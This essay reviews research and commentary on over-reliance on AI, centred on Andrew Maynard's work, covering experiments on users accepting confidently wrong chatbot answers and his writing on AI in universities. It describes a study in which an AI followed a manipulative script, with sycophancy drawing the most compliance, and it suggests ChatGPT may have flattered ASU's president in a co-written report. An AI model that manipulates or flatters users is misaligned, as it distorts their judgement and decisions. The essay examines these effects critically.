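Two sets of experiments from 2026 come closer to the behaviour that worries Maynard. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems designed to suggest a tempting wrong answer. Many participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five, and access to it raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

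Even with this surrender, these results imply that people would do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This assumes they relied on it to the same extent whatever its accuracy. Someone who has found chatbots mostly reliable isn't foolish to follow one, and experiments that plant errors in the answers will make the habit look worse than it usually is.

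In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to get round this problem by using an AI that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. In the second, the researchers replaced the live AI with pre-written wrong answers, and people declined 44% of the time without them and 3% with them. A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI were right 10% of the time and their average confidence was 76 out of 100. Those without it were right 28% of the time and their average confidence was 30.

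The researchers conclude that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but delegating to it may still have been sensible if participants expected it to be as good as other chatbots they had used. Even so, the decline in "I don't know" answers matters for Maynard's argument because it suggests that an available answer affects whether people think they know enough to answer, as well as which answer they give.

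Neither team showed that fluency or warmth was the cause. Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency of pilots, doctors and others to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Maynard distinguishes this from his own hypothesis, in which a chatbot triggers forms of trust that people developed for one another. Both accounts predict that people will follow wrong answers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep the answers the same and vary how the chatbot delivers them, for instance by comparing a polished reply with a hesitant one. Maynard proposes experiments of this kind.

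### What keeps people alert

Maynard expects people to be more careful, and the effect to weaken, when they have been warned about the AI, know a decision is important, repeatedly see the AI fail, know the subject well, or are comparing several sources. Experiments now offer evidence on some of these conditions.

Financial incentives help a little. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants before every question that they would gain or lose money by answering. People with access to AI then responded "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people who faced the same stakes without AI. Shaw and Nave gave participants immediate feedback, 20 cents per correct answer and entry in a small lottery. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% without these measures. Since the payment and the feedback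 came together, it is unclear which did more. It is also hard to infer from such small sums how someone would treat advice about surgery.

Seeing the AI fail may help less than Maynard hopes. Landes and colleagues found that an LLM's past performance made no difference to how much people followed its moral advice. But moral dilemmas rarely have an answer that anyone can check, so the finding may not extend to tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic or travel bookings.

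Warnings are of the most practical interest because a developer or a third party could add them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that monitors a conversation and alerts the user when the AI is being manipulative. They assigned 150 people to five groups, who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that followed a manipulative script. Without the tool, people complied with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the tool also required a written response, compliance was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other figure. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance.

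With about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the written response. Still, its result is evidence against assuming that more effortful reflection always protects people better. Maynard had suggested testing similar "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make users think before they receive or accept an AI's answer. Earlier researchers had found that these techniques reduced over-reliance in simpler tasks.

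Four in five participants in the trial flagged no manipulative turns, and those who received the effective warnings reported no greater awareness than the others. Participants flagged sycophancy 4% of the time but complied with it 77% of the time, the highest compliance rate of the five kinds of manipulation tested. This fits Maynard's view that people find a machine's flattery hard to detect, although the experiment had no human flatterer for comparison.

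### The intelligent user trap

In his paper, Maynard speculates that sophisticated people may be more vulnerable than others, and he offers several reasons. They may use AI more and integrate it more deeply into their thinking. They may also be too confident that they would notice a problem. A programmer who catches every invented function name might not notice that the AI has influenced which solutions they consider. Finally, clever people are good at finding justifications. Maynard cites work by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that people with better numerical skills were more politically polarised in how they interpreted data. He suggests that such people might defend AI-influenced beliefs with equal skill.

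So far the evidence points the other way. Shaw and Nave found that the chatbot's errors had less effect on people who enjoy effortful thinking and on people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In their second experiment, frequent users of the chatbot scored about the same on intelligence as people who rarely used it, and slightly lower on enjoyment of thinking. Maynard's assumption that sophisticated people use AI more therefore did not hold in the laboratory. Trust in AI predicted surrender much more strongly than either trait did.

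These results weaken the speculation but do not rule it out. The participants were new to the tool, whereas Maynard's programmer has worked with AI for months. The speculation is also that AI influences which problems seem worth solving, and a test in which each problem had one correct answer would not detect that.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, expects AI to harm less prepared students more, because students can only test its claims against what they already know. He argues that giving everyone in a class the same AI is therefore likely to widen the gap between strong and weak students. He also warns that experts who trust an AI too much can use their reputation to make its errors more credible, and may do more harm than novices who check its claims.

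### Does accuracy remove the problem?

The experiments on wrong answers don't show what happens to someone who spends years using an AI that is nearly always right. Maynard cites a study by Michael Gerlich (2025), who surveyed 666 people and found that more frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. As Maynard acknowledges, this is only a correlation. Heavy use might weaken critical thinking, people who dislike critical thinking might use AI more, or time pressure might cause both.

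Kubsch gives a reason to think any damage would be reversible. He separates readers' automatic check of a claim against what they know from their willingness to act on that check. Readers slow down at a sentence that contradicts what they know, even when the task requires them to ignore the contradiction, which suggests that the check continues. An AI's confident prose may overcome their willingness to stop and investigate. Maynard, by contrast, suggests that the AI may never arouse doubt. If Kubsch is right, teachers could train readers to stop and investigate, although he acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this kind of vigilance when an AI is confidently wrong.

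Kubsch also argues that making AI more trustworthy cannot be enough, because a safe classroom tool does not protect students when they use other tools. This is a stronger argument for vigilance than Maynard's claim about perfectly accurate AI, because it depends only on people sometimes using worse systems. Kubsch recommends that students scrutinise claims in proportion to how likely they are to be wrong, since verifying every sentence would use up the time that the AI was supposed to save. Teachers would gradually withdraw their support as students learn to judge that likelihood for themselves.

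## How does Maynard think universities and individuals should work with AI?

Maynard generally urges people to use AI deliberately rather than avoid it. Much of his advice draws on trials he runs himself and then writes up. In one, he had a 400-page document after four days with Deep Research, a tool that OpenAI launched in February 2025. Scrutinising an AI's claims in proportion to the risk of error is manageable for a single answer but much harder for a document of that length.

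### A dissertation in four days

Deep Research is slower than a standard chatbot, taking between five and 30 minutes per run. According to the University of Sydney (2025), the user submits a request and the AI may ask questions to narrow it. The AI then searches the web, reads up to hundreds of sources, and organises what it finds into a report with citations.

In *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?*, Maynard explains that he had been using the tool for short reports and tried to get a complete dissertation out of it to see how much further he could push it. Four days gave him time for many runs, so he presumably built up the text in parts. He did the final formatting himself, published the document and wrote that, "for all its flaws", it "blew me away".

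Kucharski, who works on immunity to the virus that causes COVID-19, tested the tool soon afterwards and was less impressed. In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, he concluded that such apps produce "a non-scientist's idea of quality science". A dissertation could have 400 pages and a full set of references and still fit that description. Its length is an example of what Maynard later called an honest non-signal, because 400 pages written by software don't show that anyone has learned much about the subject.

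Maynard drew his broadest conclusion before the trial. After a day with the tool, he wrote in a post listed by the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, which he directs, that he was beginning to wonder when people would see scholarship without AI as "an anachronism". That may well prove right if it means that most scholars will use AI for something, but it doesn't follow that they should let AI write their dissertations.

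The tools have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) records that deep research gained a visual browser in July 2025. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict its searches to trusted sites and interrupt it with new instructions. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz, a Harvard professor, describes getting Claude to do frontier research in physics, but he found it so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to judge the accuracy of its work.

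By September 2026 OpenAI had what it called an automated research intern. The company defined this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks that could take a skilled researcher a few days, with a human directing it (Gear Live, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

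### Leaders or bystanders

In *Universities need to step up their AGI game*, Maynard argues that universities must decide whether to lead or stand by as society adapts to advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others are already pushing towards a future in which AI changes everything. Maynard's criticism is therefore about universities' public role as well as their teaching.

His other work gives some idea of what leading would involve. In 2024 Maynard revisited a plan for a university school devoted to advanced technology transitions, and in November 2025 he suggested that universities should do more about the mental health risks of AI. The most detailed picture is in *The Legacy of Early 21st-Century Academia*, a report from April 2025 in which imagined scholars in 2100 look back at the universities of the 2020s. Maynard conceived and outlined the report, and AI wrote the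 first draft. The title page credits ChatGPT with preparing the report and Maynard with reviewing and editing it.

The report has three scenarios. In "Augmented Partner", every researcher in 2100 directs AI systems that suggest hypotheses, search the literature, run simulations and draft papers, and every student has an AI tutor. The imagined scholars credit universities that brought AI into teaching early, had psychologists and ethicists work alongside engineers, and published their tools openly. Those universities also stopped rewarding academics for rushing out results. Together, these steps form a plan for a university that wants to lead. The names of the other two scenarios, "AGI Supersession" and "Controlled Plateau", imply that AGI overtakes human scholars in the first and that AI levels off under human control in the second.

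The imagined scholars also repeatedly praise Michael Crow, the president of ASU, and often call his approach visionary. Maynard's initiative reports to Crow. A reader can't tell whether Maynard's outline called for this praise or ChatGPT added it to please him. This kind of uncertainty makes it harder to judge a text that a person and an AI wrote together.

One annex concerns the "artisanal intellectual", an idea Maynard also explored in a newsletter post and a podcast. In *The Artisanal Intellectual in the Age of AI*, he asks how AI is changing the value of human intellectual labour. The term suggests a comparison with crafts. Factories can make chairs cheaply, but some buyers still want a handmade one. Similarly, people might value a history book because a historian spent years in the archives and thought the argument through.

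The comparison has limits. A buyer can visit the joiner's workshop, but a reader may not be able to tell a historian's paragraph from an AI model's, so artisanal scholars would need a way to prove how they worked. Hand-made furniture also supports far fewer people than furniture-making did before factories, and an artisanal market for scholarship might pay for only a few of the many academics universities employ.

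### Teaching with AI

In *The future of being human*, an essay for the Yidan Prize, an education award, Maynard (2025) raises three questions for education: what makes people who they are when machines can imitate so much of what they do, how people can create value when intelligence is effectively free, and how to prepare students to create things that have meaning for them. By "free" he means that anyone with a smartphone can consult a system that may outdo a human teacher, though he concedes this is an oversimplification. He wants places of learning to combine human and artificial intelligence.

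The essay doesn't say what students should stop learning or what they should learn instead. If Kubsch is right that students can only test an AI's claims against what they already know, they still need to learn facts even if intelligence is free.

In August 2025 Maynard urged teachers to stop asking students to show the prompt they had used, because the original prompt is not useful. A student who pastes in a friend's expert prompt and submits whatever comes back would have a better-looking prompt than one who starts with a vague question and spends an hour challenging the answers. A week later, Maynard described developing a prompt to help ChatGPT find evidence of learning in students' long, meandering conversations with AI. Whole conversations are better evidence than opening prompts, but a teacher who relies on ChatGPT to interpret them is delegating the kind of judgement that Maynard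 later worried about people losing.

Despite his enthusiasm, in May 2024 he questioned whether generative AI was mature enough for schools and universities to be rushing it into every part of education. That July he recommended that every undergraduate take at least one course in which the class watches science fiction films in full, even though this might look like an inefficient use of time.

It is hard to judge how much students gain from this teaching. In *Explore our work with AI*, the Future of Being Human initiative describes outcomes such as "transformed students" as real but "structurally resistant to measurement". It offers figures on its reach "as texture, never as justification". This is a reasonable position on changes in outlook, but a teacher could measure whether students notice more of an AI's mistakes after a course than before it, much as Shaw and Nave measured how often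 people followed a chatbot's wrong answers.

### Tools for everyday use

In October 2025 Maynard and Jeffrey Abbott, a venture capitalist, published *AI and the Art of Being Human*, a guide for general readers (Abbott and Maynard, 2025). It offers 21 tools based on four attitudes: curiosity, intentionality, clarity and care. The Curiosity Loop, for example, is for people who feel threatened by AI. They notice their reaction, question their assumptions, try one small experiment and reflect on what happened.

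The Mirror Test is for moments when an AI seems to know something uncanny about its user. The user asks what exactly the AI showed, what that assumes about them, and what it could not capture. Abbott and Maynard demonstrate it with Wei Lin, a fictional 15-year-old in Singapore who draws a hesitant self-portrait and has an AI improve it. He answers the first question by noting that the AI's picture is skilful and makes him look confident, but feels like someone else. The second question reveals an assumption in the software, perhaps that a good portrait is a polished one. He answers the third by saying that the AI missed his uncertainty about who he is becoming, which he considers the truest thing about him. He then draws another portrait, using both versions without copying either.

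The exercise turns a vague unease into something Wei Lin can act on. But Abbott and Maynard wrote the story so that the exercise would work, and they sometimes treat their fiction as evidence. They say they have seen in their own work that curiosity compounds in ways defensive strategies cannot, but their example is an invented investor whose curiosity makes his fund succeed. They defend using fiction by saying that real experience with AI is too recent to be much of a guide. That is a good reason to explore possibilities through stories, but not to use them to show that a technique works.

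The Intent Map is a grid with four boxes, for the values a person won't compromise, the outcomes they want, the lines they won't cross and the measures they will use to judge whether they are succeeding. It could help people decide when it is fine to use AI for an email and when doing so risks "a whole lot of unexpected hurt", a question Maynard raises in *The hidden risks of using AI to write emails*.

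Suppose a manager wants help with a crowded inbox. She wants to be honest with her staff about whether she has read their messages, and to answer everyone within a day. She decides never to use AI for condolences or complaints, and never to paste confidential messages into a chatbot. To check whether this works, she counts how often people write back because a reply missed their point. An email's purpose matters more than its wording. Few people would mind if AI drafted a message about a room booking, but a condolence note means something partly because the sender took the trouble to write it, so a colleague who learns that AI wrote it may feel hurt however kind the words are.

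Readers can also get two AI-readable versions of the book free. According to *AI Literacy and Agility Resources for Community Colleges and Universities*, one is a PDF of the complete text with an embedded prompt, which teachers can upload to a chatbot to produce lesson materials. The other draws on a shorter edition and lets a student's chatbot act as a guide and tutor. People who would never buy the book can therefore use its tools, but some readers will learn how to question AI from a chatbot that may leave out or distort the parts they most need.

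### Maynard's own use of AI

In ASU News' *Lessons on maintaining your humanity in the world of AI technology* (2025), Maynard says AI played "rather a lot" of a role in writing the book. He and Abbott worked with ChatGPT over several months to record their ideas and plan a structure, then had Claude draft chapters from detailed plans. Maynard says the stories and tools "are all the products of AI", though he and Abbott seeded and refined them. In the book, they present the tools as drawn from their own experience. Both accounts can be true, but readers would need to know which parts came from experience to decide how far to trust the tools.

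Three months after the book came out, Maynard posted the paper in which he warned that helpful AI may get past people's vigilance. He used Claude 4.5 as a research and writing assistant for the paper and described this in a post titled "I cracked and wrote an academic paper using AI". The title suggests he had resisted using AI for academic papers longer than for books and reports.

This raises the question of whether Maynard's own scrutiny held up, though it doesn't make the hypothesis wrong. The January version of the paper misdescribed what Hackenburg and colleagues had compared, but people make such mistakes without AI too.

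The report set in 2100 gives clearer evidence, because AI wrote its first draft. The report has five annexes according to its preamble but two according to its introduction. A passage on Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's research into bias in facial recognition links to a *Guardian* article about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Maynard missed both errors when he reviewed the text. They are minor, and he warns readers to verify critical facts themselves, but that warning leaves readers to do checking that an author would normally do.

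Disclosure tells readers that an author used AI, but many academics object mainly to what researchers lose by using it. In *My Adventure in AI-Assisted “Writing” and Detection* (Opinio Juris, 2026), a scholar grades ten levels of AI use, up to generating a whole paper. The scholar accepts the first three, which include compiling a bibliography, but regards levels four to nine as research misconduct. These include designing an outline and drafting passages, both of which Abbott and Maynard had AI do for their book.

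The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* argues that writing is part of thinking. A scientist may struggle with a paragraph for an hour before realising that the problem is the argument, not the wording. Someone who has AI write the paragraph may never find the problem. The article cites decades of research on how students learn by writing. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), an academic refuses to examine students who use generative AI for their writing. The academic rejects the argument that this is unfair to non-native English speakers, because correcting a student's grammar takes little time compared with teaching them to write well, though this is only true for students whose supervisors are willing to do it.

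PhD training also depends on supervisors wanting students. The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research* (2026) notes that academics now use ChatGPT for help they might once have sought from PhD students. In October 2025 Maynard began a series on AI misuse between students and their supervisors with the case of a supervisor who insists on using AI in ways that put the student in a difficult position.

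Maynard learned to do research decades before chatbots existed, so he can judge a draft in ways that a new doctoral student cannot. His example is therefore weak evidence for whether students should work as he does. Johan Fourie, who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex in writing his paper on the subject, recommends that authors write their own account before using AI to help with the language. Students who did this would still have to find the faults in their arguments, and those working in a second language would get help with their English. Fourie acknowledges that the evidence is uneven.
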